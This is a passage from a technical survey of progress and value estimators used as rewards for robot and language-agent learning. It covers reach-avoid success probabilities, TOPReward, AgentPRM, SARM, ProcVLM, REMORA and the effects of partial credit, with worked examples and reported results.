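with equality if w lies on a shortest path. Standard methods estimate a value from the next state's value, so information about a goal 1,000 steps away has to pass through 1,000 updates, each adding some error. Joining two halves at a time takes about 10 in the best case. Park and colleagues restrict w to states that a recording visited between s and g, because a search over all states would pick whichever w the network overrates most.

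### The value of which policy

Like temporal distance, a discounted value depends on the policy. Suppose that nine in ten recorded attempts at the mug task take route B and the rest take route A. At γ = 0.95, the value at the moment of choice is 0.373 for the policy that generated the data and 0.539 for the best policy, which always takes route A. In theory, the best policy's value is the ideal potential for reward shaping.

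Fitting γ^T to the recordings estimates the value of the recorded behavior. To get closer to the value of the best behavior, many methods penalize underestimates more than overestimates, which moves the estimate towards the best results in the data. Ma and colleagues trained a variant of VIP that learned only the value of the behavior in the videos. It beat earlier image networks on the easier kitchen tasks but did much worse than VIP on the harder ones. The variant also lacked the term that pulls first and last frames together, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered.

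Favoring the best results can bring back the survivorship error when outcomes depend on luck. On route A, copying the value of the successes gives 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, which no policy can achieve. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the multiplication rule makes the same mistake if it treats every recorded step as one the agent can repeat at will. In their example, a teleporter makes the whole trip to the goal either 2 or 11 steps long, with equal chance. At γ = 0.99, the rule gives a value of 0.980, as if the trip always took 2 steps. The true value is 0.938, and more data doesn't correct the error.

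The GTRL system adds a one-step estimate that averages over the recorded outcomes, and trains on goals taken from other recordings. Across four simulated mazes with teleporters, it succeeded 42.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.5% for Transitive RL. On five tasks that require joining short recordings, GTRL averaged 35.2% and Transitive RL 9.8%. The extra goals probably contributed more to this second gap than the one-step estimate did, since Transitive RL never trains on a start and goal that no single recording connects.

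All of these values also depend on what counts as reaching the goal. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) examined methods that treat a complete recorded state as the goal, including the arm's pose and speed. In one simulated attempt to move a cube, an undiscounted distance estimate trained this way stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached its target, because the arm was not in the recorded pose. When the goal covered only the variables the user specified, such as the cube's position, average success on arm tasks rose from 24.5% to 55.0%. A VIP goal picture that shows the arm may have the same problem, since a finished task could still look unfinished if the arm is somewhere else.

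## Probability of eventual success: reach-avoid values and TOPReward

When γ is 1 and the only reward is 1 for finishing, the discounted value equals the success probability, which is 0.90 for route A and 0.99 for route B. Route B would still score higher if its better grip took ten thousand extra steps instead of ten.

### Reaching the goal before failing

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, define this probability with two sets of states. The goal set G contains every state that counts as finished. The failure set F contains states from which no available action leads out, such as a mug in pieces. An attempt ends when it enters either set. If τ_G and τ_F are the numbers of steps until the agent first enters G and F (infinite if it never does), then

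V(s) = Pr(τ_G < τ_F, starting from s)

An attempt ends as soon as it enters G or F, so it collects a single reward of 1 if it enters G first and nothing otherwise. The return is therefore 1 exactly when τ_G is smaller than τ_F, and its average is the probability of that event. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem, and the probability is a reach-avoid value.

He, Liu and Ji (2024), in *Scalable Signal Temporal Logic Guided Reinforcement Learning via Value Function Space Optimization*, reach the same result for the best policy by working backwards from the goal. They use the rule that a state's value is the average value of the states that may follow it. Without a discount, this rule doesn't determine every value. If an arm stands still, its next state is the same as its current one, so the rule becomes V(s) = V(s), which holds for any number. The correct probability is the smallest non-negative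 solution, which is 0 for an arm that never moves, but a network that learned from the rule alone could give that arm a high score. With a discount γ below 1, the rule for that arm becomes V(s) = γV(s), which only 0 satisfies.

The designer has some freedom in choosing F. A mug lying unbroken on the floor doesn't belong in F if the arm can pick it up again. But the designer can end the attempt whenever the mug touches the floor, which makes the value the chance of finishing without dropping it.

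### Choosing a plan by its chance of success

Park and colleagues use this value for planning, not as a reward. Their system, VINE, has a planner and a controller, both built on π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model. Before the robot moves, the planner describes the scene as a list of objects and their relations. It then proposes subgoals, such as pushing a clock aside, and for each one predicts the resulting scene and estimates the chance of success from there. It searches a tree of these steps and passes the path with the highest value to the controller.

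The estimates need data from failed attempts, so the team's operators recorded every strategy, including bad ones. On a real robot arm, the tasks were to put a sponge or a towel in a cabinet and close the lid. In the sponge task, a clock was in the way.

| Strategy | Successful demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Sponge: push the clock aside first | 20 of 21 |
| Sponge: take the clock out first | 9 of 19 |
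| Sponge: leave the clock where it is | 1 of 20 |
| Towel: fold it first | 18 of 20 |
| Towel: put it in unfolded | 3 of 20 |

Folding the towel takes extra time, so a step count fitted only to successes would penalize it. But folding raises the probability of success from 15% to 90%.

In simulation, Park and colleagues compared VINE with a version that had no failure data and ranked plans by the language model's own confidence in them. Failure data raised the average success rate from 50.0% to 61.1% on plugging chargers into a power strip, and from 66.3% to 75.2% on packing a drawer. The gains were largest in arrangements that the training data didn't cover. When they instead trained π0 on the failures, with a reward label on each attempt, its success rate fell on both tasks. On the real arm, VINE averaged 62.5% success over four conditions, compared with 47.5% for π0.

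The planner's learned score isn't quite the probability in the proof, so it can't be read directly as a success rate. First, the training target for an intermediate subgoal is γ times the value of the next one, with γ below 1, so each extra subgoal lowers the score a little. The appendix argues that this hardly affects the ranking when the search compares plans of similar depth. Second, the training error treats overestimates and underestimates differently. The main text sets the weight at 0.7, which the formula applies to underestimates, so a state from which the last step succeeds half the time would score 0.7. The appendix calls for a weight below 0.5, which would push scores down instead.

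The probabilities also reflect how often human operators succeed, but the robot's controller has to carry out the plan. With the towel from the demonstrations, VINE succeeded in 55% of trials, although 90% of the demonstrations in which operators folded it had succeeded. These probabilities may be good enough for ranking strategies, but they are a poor forecast of how often the robot will succeed. In another experiment, the team trained VINE on 600 attempts by the robot's own policy at four simulated tasks. Average success rose only from 38.9% to 40.6%, but these tasks offered no choice of strategy, so a planner could not help much.

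### Done now and will be done

The chance that a task will be completed differs from the chance that it is already complete. While the arm carries the mug, the chance that the task is already complete is 0, but the chance that it will be completed is 0.90 with the rim grip and 0.99 with the firm grip. The two are equal only at the end, when both are 1 if the mug is on the shelf and 0 if it is in pieces. The chance of eventual completion also depends on which policy acts next, whereas a model can judge from the video alone whether the task is already complete.

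A perfect judge of completion would give 0 until the last step and 1 afterwards, the same late signal that makes learning slow. If a completion score rises gradually during an attempt, the model must be either unsure whether the task is complete or giving partial credit for a half-finished task. Zhang and colleagues note that success-detection models measure progress only indirectly, by assuming that a state with a higher likelihood of completion is closer to success. That assumption is often reasonable, but it doesn't make the score a forecast of eventual success.

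### TOPReward

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, build a progress score from a completion judgement. They use a pretrained vision-language model without training it further. The program gives the model the video so far and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, with the instruction filled in. It then asks whether the statement is true. The program ignores whatever answer the model would write and reads off the probability of "True" as the next word. The score is the logarithm of that probability:

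r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

A score of 0 means certainty, −2.3 means 10% and −4.6 means 1%.

Chen and colleagues suspected that openly available models interpret robot videos better than their written numbers indicate. An earlier method, GVL, asks a model to write a progress value for each frame in a shuffled set. The rank correlation between score and time on 497 successful recordings was 0.32 for GVL and 0.94 for TOPReward, both using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B. Robometer, trained on about a million recordings, reached 0.86.

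Chen and colleagues also tested whether the score depends on the instruction. They scored finished videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions and measured how much of the total weight fell on the correct pairs. The share was 0.42 for TOPReward, 0.15 for Robometer and 0.05 by chance. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, TOPReward ranked a random success above a random failure 93.9% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model and 96.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 93.0% for Robometer's trained success output. This is good evidence that the model can detect a finished task.

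However, that test used more than the simple score. It combined the rise in the gap between "True" and "False" over the video with the answer to a separate yes-or-no question about the whole video. It put both on a common scale using averages over all the test attempts, which a robot judging a single attempt would need in advance.

Several results show that TOPReward's output isn't a calibrated probability, even of completion. For 150 successful videos with the right instruction, the average score was −1.68, a probability of about 19%. With wrong instructions, it was −5.04, or less than 1%. Some of the remaining probability may have gone to other wordings of the answer. The score also depends heavily on formatting. When Chen and colleagues put the same question in the usual chat format, the score's correlation with time fell from 0.95 to 0.50 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

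The paper's smooth curves from 0 to 1 come from rescaling each video's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A failed attempt whose probability of "True" rises only from 0.01% to 0.2% would therefore also reach 1. The rescaling needs the complete video, so a robot can't use it while working, and Chen and colleagues use it only for evaluation and plots.

The unscaled score works during an attempt, but it is an odd reward because it is logarithmic. A rise from 0.1% to 1% gives the same reward as a rise from 10% to 100%, so fluctuations between two tiny probabilities can outweigh completing the task. Chen and colleagues use the score more cautiously, to weight recorded actions for imitation. Each stretch of video gets a weight of exp(0.2 × the change in score), capped at 2. A tenfold rise in probability gives a weight of 1.58 and a tenfold fall gives 0.63, so if setting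 the mug down on route B lowers the score, the policy still learns that action, but less strongly.

TOPReward tested these weights on six real tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Over 10 trials per task, with partial credit for finished subtasks, the weighted policies scored 40.7 out of 60 in total, and plain imitation scored 28.7. The weighted policy did better on every task. The experiment didn't include weights from any other progress score, so it doesn't show that the completion judgement caused the improvement.

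A model that judges completion better may estimate progress worse, because its scores should stay low until the task is finished. The results give slight support for this. The 32-billion-parameter model detected success better than the 8-billion-parameter model, but its rescaled scores were further from annotated progress, with an average error of 0.19 against 0.13 on the 497 recordings. Zhang and colleagues describe scores from such untrained models as a semantic prior, or a general sense of what the finished task looks like. No version of TOPReward receives information about the policy, so none can forecast how often that policy will succeed.

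### Repeated attempts by language agents

The direct way to measure the chance of completing a task is to try many times from the same point and count the successes. This is much easier with a text-based agent than with a robot. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) does this in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Its system, AgentPRM, is named after the "process reward model", the language-model field's term for an estimator that scores individual steps.

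The current policy attempts each task several times. A program groups the attempts that share the same history and next action, and labels that step with their average return, which can be discounted. With no discount (γ = 1), the label is the fraction of those attempts that succeeded, so a step with only one attempt gets a label of 0 or 1. Because histories branch, the labels for late steps probably average fewer attempts than those for early steps.

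A language model learns to predict these labels, and the policy then learns to choose actions with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the policy that made the attempts. Choudhury repeated this cycle three times, with 10,000 attempts in each round. Success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. Letting the model pick the best of 16 proposed actions at each turn raised success to 91.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model not trained on the game, scored 76.1% with the same prompt.

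In the same experiments, training a policy too long against a fixed estimator could lower its success rate. In one run, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the learned score kept rising. Choudhury tried training several estimators on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would give a warning, but all their scores rose too. The estimator had learned an earlier policy's odds of success in the situations that policy reached, and the new policy reached different ones.

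Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) also use the name *AgentPRM*, but for a different system. Their estimator learns a step's expected future success, which they call promise, and the change in that number from one step to the next, which they call progress. In their example, a web agent must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. The detour leads away from the target page but raises the chance of success, as putting the mug down does on route B.

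The paper compares this with an older labelling method that runs 16 attempts from each step and labels the step 1 if any of them succeeds. That label measures whether the policy can finish from a step at all, not how reliably it does so. A step with a 10% chance of success gets a label of 1 about 81% of the time, and routes A and B both get 1 almost always.

Xi and colleagues instead collect 16 attempts per task and use the estimator's predictions for later steps to help label earlier ones, which avoids restarting from every step. They tested the estimators by letting an agent search, trying eight actions from each of eight saved positions and keeping the best. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent using a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 76.0% of the time with their estimator, 70.5% with the any-success labels, which required 1.9 times as much generated text, and 54.5% with an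 estimator that gave every step the final outcome of its attempt. In BabyAI, a grid-world game, the three results were within two points of each other.

The search relies on trying an action and then undoing it, which is easy in a simulated shop but harder with a real purchase. Choudhury rejects this kind of search for agents because actions in an external environment can have unknown and random effects.

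### The data behind a calibrated number

An estimator is calibrated if, among the states it scores at 0.9, about nine in ten lead to success. It can't learn calibration from successful demonstrations alone, because every label is 1.

A weak policy has the opposite problem. The untrained arm gets through each of the four stages of the mug task one time in ten, so its chance of success is 0.0001 at the start, 0.001 after the first stage, 0.01 after the second and 0.1 after the third. Sixteen attempts from the end of the second stage would include at least one success only 15% of the time, so most such states would get a label of 0, the same as a broken mug. The logarithm of the probability would rise evenly from stage to stage, but the designer would need to see enough successes to estimate it.

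The probability of eventual success changes as the policy improves. If the success rate of each stage rises to 90%, the probability at the start rises from 0.0001 to 0.66, and an estimator trained on the early attempts is then badly wrong. The training data therefore have to come from the policy that will act, or one close to it.

The number of attempts needed depends on the decision. By the usual formula for comparing two rates (5% significance, 80% power), telling route A's 0.90 from route B's 0.99 takes about 100 attempts on each route, and telling 0.98 from 0.99 takes about 2,300 on each. The designer has to count attempts rather than frames, because all the frames of one attempt share a single outcome. VINE's 20 or so demonstrations per strategy are enough to show that the clock must move, but too few to distinguish two strategies that both usually work.

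### No objection to delay

If the success probability is accurate, rewarding the agent with the undiscounted change in score ranks policies correctly, because the final score is the attempt's outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take either route. Setting the mug down, as in route B, raises the score from 0.945 to 0.99 and earns a small reward. Going straight to the shelf with the rim grip lowers the score to 0.90.

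However, this reward doesn't favor finishing sooner. An arm that holds the mug safely has the same chance of success now as in an hour, so waiting doesn't lower its score. If it tries a last move that works with probability p from a state that scores p, the average change in score is zero, the same as for hovering. Adding the success reward makes trying better than never trying, but without a discount the arm can still delay the attempt indefinitely.

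A step limit is the simplest remedy. ALFWorld attempts end after 30 actions in Choudhury's tests, and WebShop attempts end after 6 rounds in Xi and colleagues' tests, so both systems learn the chance of finishing in time. Under such a limit, a route's value drops abruptly when too few steps remain to finish it, instead of decreasing steadily with each extra step. With 15 steps left, route B is worth 0 and route A 0.90, while with 20 or more steps left, route B is better by 0.09. The estimator must also know how many steps remain, because the value of the same image can depend on that number.

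For the porcelain mug, or a browser agent about to send an irreversible payment, the user wants to ignore speed up to a generous limit. That is the wrong choice for a factory that cares about output, but a calibrated probability is still useful there if the designer estimates time separately. The user can then set one penalty for a failure and another for each step, as RECAP does with its failure cost, and change either without collecting new data for the estimator.

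## Fraction of subtasks completed: SARM, ProcVLM and REMORA

Estimating a success probability takes many attempts by the current policy, whereas the subtask fraction needs only recordings and a list of the task's stages, and its definition doesn't depend on the policy. It is also meant to tie the score to what the robot has achieved instead of how long it has been working. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adopted it because some T-shirts need far more flattening than others before folding, so with t/T labels, the same fully flattened state could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

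### Fixed labels at the stage boundaries

SARM starts with a list of stages that people write for each task. Annotators watch each recording and mark where every stage begins and ends. A program then works out what share of the recording each stage took, and averages the shares over all M recordings:

ᾱₖ = (1/M) · Σᵢ (length of stage k in recording i) / (length of recording i)

The end of stage k gets the label Pₖ = ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱₖ in every recording. A frame at time t inside the stage gets

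y = Pₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖ · (t − sₖ) / (eₖ − sₖ)

where sₖ and eₖ are the times at which stage k starts and ends in that recording.

Suppose the stages are flattening the shirt, folding it and putting it away, and two people demonstrate the task. The first has an easy shirt and takes 10, 30 and 10 seconds. The second takes 120, 24 and 6 seconds. The stages take up 20%, 60% and 20% of the first recording and 80%, 16% and 4% of the second, so the average shares are 50%, 38% and 12%.

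| Moment | t/T, first person | t/T, second person | SARM label for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt flat | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Halfway through folding | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Shirt folded | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The two recordings now agree at the end of every stage. The new label for a flat shirt is the average of the two old ones, as it is at any stage boundary, because the summed shares up to that point equal the average elapsed fraction there. SARM therefore removes much of the noise from the elapsed fraction, but its label still largely measures time because the stage weights come from how long demonstrators took. In 500 of the shirt recordings, folding took 55% of the time, flattening took 25%, and grabbing the shirt took 5%. Within a stage, the label depends only on the elapsed fraction of that stage, so it still rises when a demonstrator pauses.

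The estimator consists of two networks with the same design. Both take the first frame of the attempt and eight recent frames, spaced a second apart, as input. One network predicts the current stage, and the other takes that stage as an additional input and predicts how far the robot is through it. SARM combines the two predictions using the stage shares. Like ReWiND, it also trains on partly rewound videos.

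### How well SARM's score worked

Chen and colleagues tested the estimator on unseen demonstrations and on a real robot's 36 attempts to fold shirts, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. A fixed rule used each attempt's scores to classify it into one of these three categories. An attempt counted as a success if its final score was above 0.8 and its average score over the last third of the attempt was above 0.6.

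| Estimator | Squared error on demonstrations | Correct verdicts on robot attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.009 | 35 of 36 |
| SARM without rewinding | 0.008 | 30 of 36 |
| ReWiND | 0.019 | 27 of 36 |

(The paper reports the verdicts as a score ρ, the number right minus the number wrong, divided by 36. SARM gets 0.94, and the version without rewinding gets 0.67. Despite the symbol, ρ is not a rank correlation.)

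Removing the rewound videos made the estimator fit the demonstrations slightly better but judge robot attempts less accurately. The demonstrations almost never go backwards, so an estimator can match them closely without learning to recognise a setback. The verdicts on robot attempts are better evidence for this reason, and also because the demonstration error measures agreement with SARM's own kind of label. SARM's advantage was much smaller on a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, where it got 30 verdicts right and ReWiND got 28. This task is shorter and has an optional stage in which one arm hands the dish to the other.

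The main policy experiment used the score to weight training data for imitation. The weight of each stretch of 25 actions, less than a second of recording, depended on how much the score changed over it. A rise above 0.01 meant full weight, a smaller rise meant partial weight, and a fall meant none. Four policies started from the same pretrained model but differed in their training data or the weights applied to it.

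| Training data | Folding a flattened shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| The 20 hours of demonstrations that took under 2 minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

With 12 trials per cell, chance could explain the differences in the middle column below the first row, but it is very unlikely to explain the 8 successes against 0 on the crumpled shirts. The comparison with ReWiND's weights also shows that the quality of the estimator matters, since the weighting method was the same.

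The weighting favours speed. Chen and colleagues say the 0.01 threshold corresponds to finishing the whole task in about 90 seconds, a pace that only the top 5% of demonstrations reached. A demonstrator who needs a full minute to flatten a badly crumpled shirt will therefore get reduced weight for that minute, however skilful the work. Even so, the SARM-weighted policy did much better on crumpled shirts than the one trained only on quick demonstrations. A plausible reason is that the weights apply to short stretches, so the policy can still learn from the good parts of a slow recording.

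Chen and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning test in simulation, using SARM's score as the reward for an arm lifting a cube. They compared the result only with further imitation learning, so the test doesn't show whether SARM's reward is better than a plain success signal.

### ProcVLM: stage budgets and visual change

SARM needs people to mark the stages of every training recording. *ProcVLM* instead uses a large vision-language model to list the steps in each video, such as "grasp the red block", and mark where each begins and ends. Feng, Shi and colleagues labeled about 400,000 recordings from 30 datasets this way, then used about 15,000 whose stages closely matched the videos for a final round of training.

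Their label gives stage k a budget based on its share of that recording, with limits:

wₖ = K · (length of stage k) / T, limited to between 0.75 and 1.25

where K is the number of stages and T the length of the recording. Dividing each wₖ by their sum gives the stage's share of the whole. A stage that takes exactly 1/K of the time has a weight of 1, and no stage can count for more than about 1.67 times as much as another.

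ProcVLM's budgets are 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27 for the first person's shirt recording and 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27 for the second person's. A flat shirt therefore gets a label of 0.27 in the first recording and 0.45 in the second. These labels are much closer than 0.20 and 0.80, but SARM's labels are identical because SARM averages the shares over the dataset, while ProcVLM uses each recording's own shares.

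ProcVLM also replaces elapsed time as the measure of progress within each stage. It spreads the stage's share of progress across frames in proportion to how much the picture changes from one to the next, so the label barely rises when a demonstrator pauses. However, visible movement may be a poor measure of useful work, since swinging the arm across the table changes the picture much more than the last few millimetres of lining up a grip. The formula also only adds progress, so the label can't fall, even if the robot drops what it is holding.

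The trained ProcVLM model is small, with 2 billion parameters, and writes out the remaining steps before giving a score. In tests on simulated tasks it had not trained on, the rank correlation between its scores and the labels was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for Robo-Dopamine, the estimator by Tan and colleagues, and 0.53 for Robometer. The estimators scored short clips in shuffled order, and Robo-Dopamine, which normally compares a scene with its starting point, got a blank image in place of the starting image. On recordings of real robots, ProcVLM without any adaptation ordered the frames of successful attempts much worse than Robo-Dopamine (0.49 against 0.91), but it was better at telling success from failure. Adapting it with one successful demonstration per task raised its ordering score to 0.91.

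Feng and colleagues then used the scores to label recorded actions as good or bad, as RECAP does, and compared the resulting policies with ordinary imitation. On ten simulated tasks, success rose from 72.8% to 74.0%. On a real arm that stacked one bowl in another, it rose from 70.8% to 83.3%. They ran 12 trials on the arm and counted a bowl that slipped out or landed beside the target as half a success, so the second gain amounts to 1.5 successes. The comparison included no other progress score.

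### REMORA: labels that fall during mistakes

Neither SARM nor ProcVLM learns from annotated mistakes. SARM's annotators mark serious mistakes, but the program leaves those recordings out, and rewound videos serve as the examples of failure. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, point out that a reversed video can be physically implausible and may look nothing like a real mistake. They collected ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings (about 15.7 hours) of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 of the recordings, something goes wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object, and the robot or its operator recovers. Annotators marked the stages and the frames in which each mistake happened.

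The labels start out like SARM's, with fixed boundaries and even growth between them. During a mistake that lasts L frames, the label falls by β per frame, and afterwards it climbs at a new rate α⁺:

β = min(α, v/L)

α⁺ = (B − (v − βL)) / (d − c)

Here α is the rate at which the label was rising before the mistake, v is its value when the mistake began, B is the label at the end of the stage, c is the frame where the mistake ends and d is the frame where the stage ends. The limit v/L keeps the label from going below 0.

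For example, suppose a stage runs from 0.4 to 0.7 and lasts 30 seconds, so the label rises by 0.01 a second. After 15 seconds, at 0.55, the robot drops the bottle, and the annotators mark the next 5 seconds as a mistake. The label falls to 0.50 over those 5 seconds. Ten seconds of the stage remain, so the label climbs by 0.02 a second to reach 0.7 by the end.

The size of the drop in the label depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes. A bottle that slips and rolls away in one second lowers the label by 0.01, though fetching it might take twenty seconds. Conversely, a long but harmless fumble lowers the label more than a quick disaster. Still, a person decides what counts as a mistake, which helps with route B. If the annotators don't mark the second grip as a mistake, this kind of label keeps rising through it, whereas with rewound videos it would count as lost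 progress.

REMORA, the estimator trained on these labels, assigns probabilities to 201 progress values. When two stages look alike, the probabilities can form two peaks. REMORA then picks the peak closest to its previous score, whereas Robometer averages them. It also keeps a memory of earlier frames.

Wang and colleagues compared REMORA with SARM's network, which they trained on the same falling labels. On parcels, REMORA's average error was 0.011 and SARM's was 0.018. On bottles, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, REMORA's error was 0.033 and SARM's was 0.035, but SARM's scores had the higher rank correlation with the labels (0.978 against 0.959). REMORA's scores were much smoother on both tasks. Picking the nearest peak mattered most on bottles, where using the median of the probabilities instead almost doubled the error.

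These results provide little evidence about whether falling labels are a better definition of progress, because both networks used them. Nobody trained a policy with the scores. Every recording in ReSTEP ends in success, so the estimator was trained on recoveries but not on attempts that end in failure.

### Who writes the list

The quality of a subtask fraction depends on the list of subtasks, and someone has to choose the stages, their order and how finely to divide them. SARM used two lists for shirts, one with five stages and one with eight. ProcVLM leaves the choice to a model and accepts several ways of dividing the same task, provided each step is one continuous action. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that bad divisions or boundaries will distort the scores. *Grana* (2026) makes the choice explicit by having the user supply the list, and the score measures completion relative to it.

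*Grana* gives every stage an equal share, so a robot halfway through the seventh of nine stages scores 6.5/9, or 0.72. With equal shares, the length of the list affects the reward. If the mug task has four stages, setting the mug on the shelf is worth 0.25. Splitting "pick up the mug" into reaching and gripping lowers that to 0.20, though the task is the same. SARM's time shares mostly avoid this. Folding took 55% of the time in the five-stage list, and the five parts it was split into in the eight-stage list took 54% in total.

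Weighting subtasks by their share of the time ignores where attempts fail. Putting the folded shirt in the corner took about 10% of the time, so it would get about 10% of the credit even if every failure happened there. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) gives each type of physical action a fixed weight based on its typical duration across the whole dataset. This reduces the effect of one group of demonstrators' habits, but the weights are still based on time and so have the same flaw.

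Writing a list for every task also takes a lot of work. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same lead author, replaces the lists with 21 general actions, such as picking, placing, folding and wiping. These cover more than 90% of the working time in 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks. The network recognises the current action and uses it to help estimate progress, but the stage of the task no longer defines progress. Chen, Zheng and colleagues went back to the label −(T − t)/T, the negative of the share of the recording that remains, because they found it easier to retrain on attempts of varying length. Adding 1 to this label gives t/T.

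SARM2's scores still seem useful as rewards. After three rounds of practice at folding crumpled shorts, a policy trained with them succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, compared with 5 for a policy trained with Robometer's scores and 2 for one trained with a success signal alone. All three started from a policy that succeeded in 4.

*ProgressCompass* (2026) gives a more direct reason to tell an estimator which stage is under way. It ran existing progress estimators twice on 552 stretches of recordings, once with the whole-task instruction and once with the current stage's instruction. With only the whole-task instruction, the estimators were often wrong about both the amount of progress and its order over time. But people wrote the stage instructions and set the stage boundaries, so the test doesn't show that a robot could find the current stage by itself.

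### Other orders and undone stages

SARM's annotators discard any recording that lacks the full sequence of stages, so the estimator learns only one route through the task. If a two-armed robot picks up the mug before it opens the cupboard, an estimator trained on the opposite order may treat the grip as the end of stage two and score it 0.5. The score may then drop to 0.25 when the door opens, although the robot has lost no progress. Skipped stages cause a similar problem. A browser agent that follows a link straight to the address form never opens the account page, so it scores at most 3 out of 4 on a simple count of finished stages.

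The later papers offer several remedies. In ReSTEP, some parcels start in the right place or the right way up, so the recordings follow four different sequences, and the label gives credit at the start for any stage already satisfied. *Grana* accepts a different valid order as input, though the user has to know that order in advance. *StructRL* (2026) requires only the dependencies between subtasks. It rewards a subtask if the robot has completed every prerequisite, in any order, so the robot with the mug in one hand would lose no reward by opening the cupboard second. However, *StructRL* bases the size of each reward on how fast the robot completes subtasks, so the reward again depends on time.

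A robot can also undo a stage it has finished. *Grana*'s formula assumes that earlier stages stay complete, so a robot that knocks the cupboard door shut while carrying the mug keeps its credit for opening it, unless the stage selector detects the change. *StructRL* rewards each subtask at most once. This stops a robot from collecting repeated rewards by dropping and picking up the mug, but it also means there is no penalty for undoing a finished stage. The action-based labels of *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* remove credit when an action reverses an earlier achievement, and record which stage the credit came from.

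An estimator also has to detect the loss, and the current image may not be enough, since a closed cupboard with a mug inside looks the same as an empty one. *RoboLongR* (2026) makes the general point that a high progress estimate doesn't establish that the robot met the earlier requirements. It gives the estimator a memory of the attempt and trains it on stage order. SARM partly addresses the problem by using a few seconds of recent frames. In one failed attempt, the robot had nearly finished folding a shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner anyway. ReWiND's estimator gave the final state a high score, while SARM's followed the actual state of the shirt.

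*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that dense progress labels are expensive and poorly suited to backtracking and recovery. Mao, Yu and colleagues train their estimator to predict relative advantage instead of absolute progress, and report 99.4% success on folding towels. Relative judgements remove the need to decide what fraction of the task a half-folded towel represents, but somebody still has to decide whether a deliberate step back counts as an improvement.

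### Partial credit

Suppose a list divides the mug task into opening the cupboard, gripping the mug, carrying it and setting it down, each worth 0.25. Route A succeeds 90% of the time and route B 99%, and every failure happens in the last stage. If a failed attempt keeps the credit for the first three stages, the average final scores are

A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975

B: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.9975

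Reliability differs by 9 points, but the scores differ by only 2.25. If failed attempts keep the credit for every earlier stage, the score gap is the reliability gap multiplied by the weight of the stage in which they fail, here 0.25. The scores depend heavily on how much credit an attempt keeps after the mug falls.

| Score after a fall | Route A | Route B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (the last stage is worth only 0.10) | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
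| 0.75 (the first three stages still count) | 0.975 | 0.9975 | 0.0225 |
| 0.25 (only the open cupboard still counts) | 0.925 | 0.9925 | 0.0675 |
| 0 (the mug is broken) | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.09 |

Route B takes ten more steps than route A, so in the second row any penalty above 0.00225 per step makes route A better. If only success counted, the penalty would have to be four times as large.

Partial credit can rank a policy that never finishes a task above one that usually does. A policy that always completes three stages but never the fourth scores 0.75, while one that finishes the whole task 70% of the time and otherwise fails in the first stage scores 0.70.

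Taking the credit back when an attempt fails can discourage the robot from trying during training. Suppose its only reward is the undiscounted change in score, its score is 0.75, and it has a probability p of completing the last stage. If it keeps the credit after a failure, trying earns 0.25p on average, which encourages practice. If a failure resets the score to zero, trying earns p − 0.75 on average, so a robot that succeeds less than three-quarters of the time learns to stop before the last stage. Keeping the credit therefore encourages the robot to try but gives it less incentive to become reliable.

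A separate success reward helps in both cases. Adding a reward of 1 for success while keeping the credit increases the difference between the routes from 0.0225 to 0.1125, and the policy that never finishes falls far behind. Using the fraction as a potential, with a score of 0 at the end of every attempt, returns the difference to exactly 0.09.

The same compression appears when people report results with partial credit. In SARM2's whiteboard-cleaning experiment, people graded each attempt in steps of 25%. The policy that practised with only a success signal completed 11 of 20 attempts, and the one trained on SARM2's scores completed 18, a gap of 35 percentage points. Their average grades were 82.5% and 97.5%, a gap of 15 points. In ProcVLM's bowl test, a robot whose bowl slipped out of the target on every trial would have had a reported success rate of 50%.

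## Likeness to earlier successes: ProgRM and RARM

To use a subtask fraction, a person or a language model must first list the stages. A program can instead derive the list from successful attempts, on the assumption that the steps they share are the ones that matter. ProgRM does this for agents that operate a phone app, and RARM does something similar for robots, using a video of one success. Both systems define progress as a match with an earlier success, so an agent that completes the task in a new way may score badly.

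### From successful runs to a recipe

*PROGRM* (2025) rejects the elapsed fraction partly because screen agents often scroll or wait without getting anywhere. ProgRM's labels come from comparing the actions in two runs, such as clicks on particular buttons. The comparison uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of actions that occurs in both runs in the same order, even if other actions come in between.

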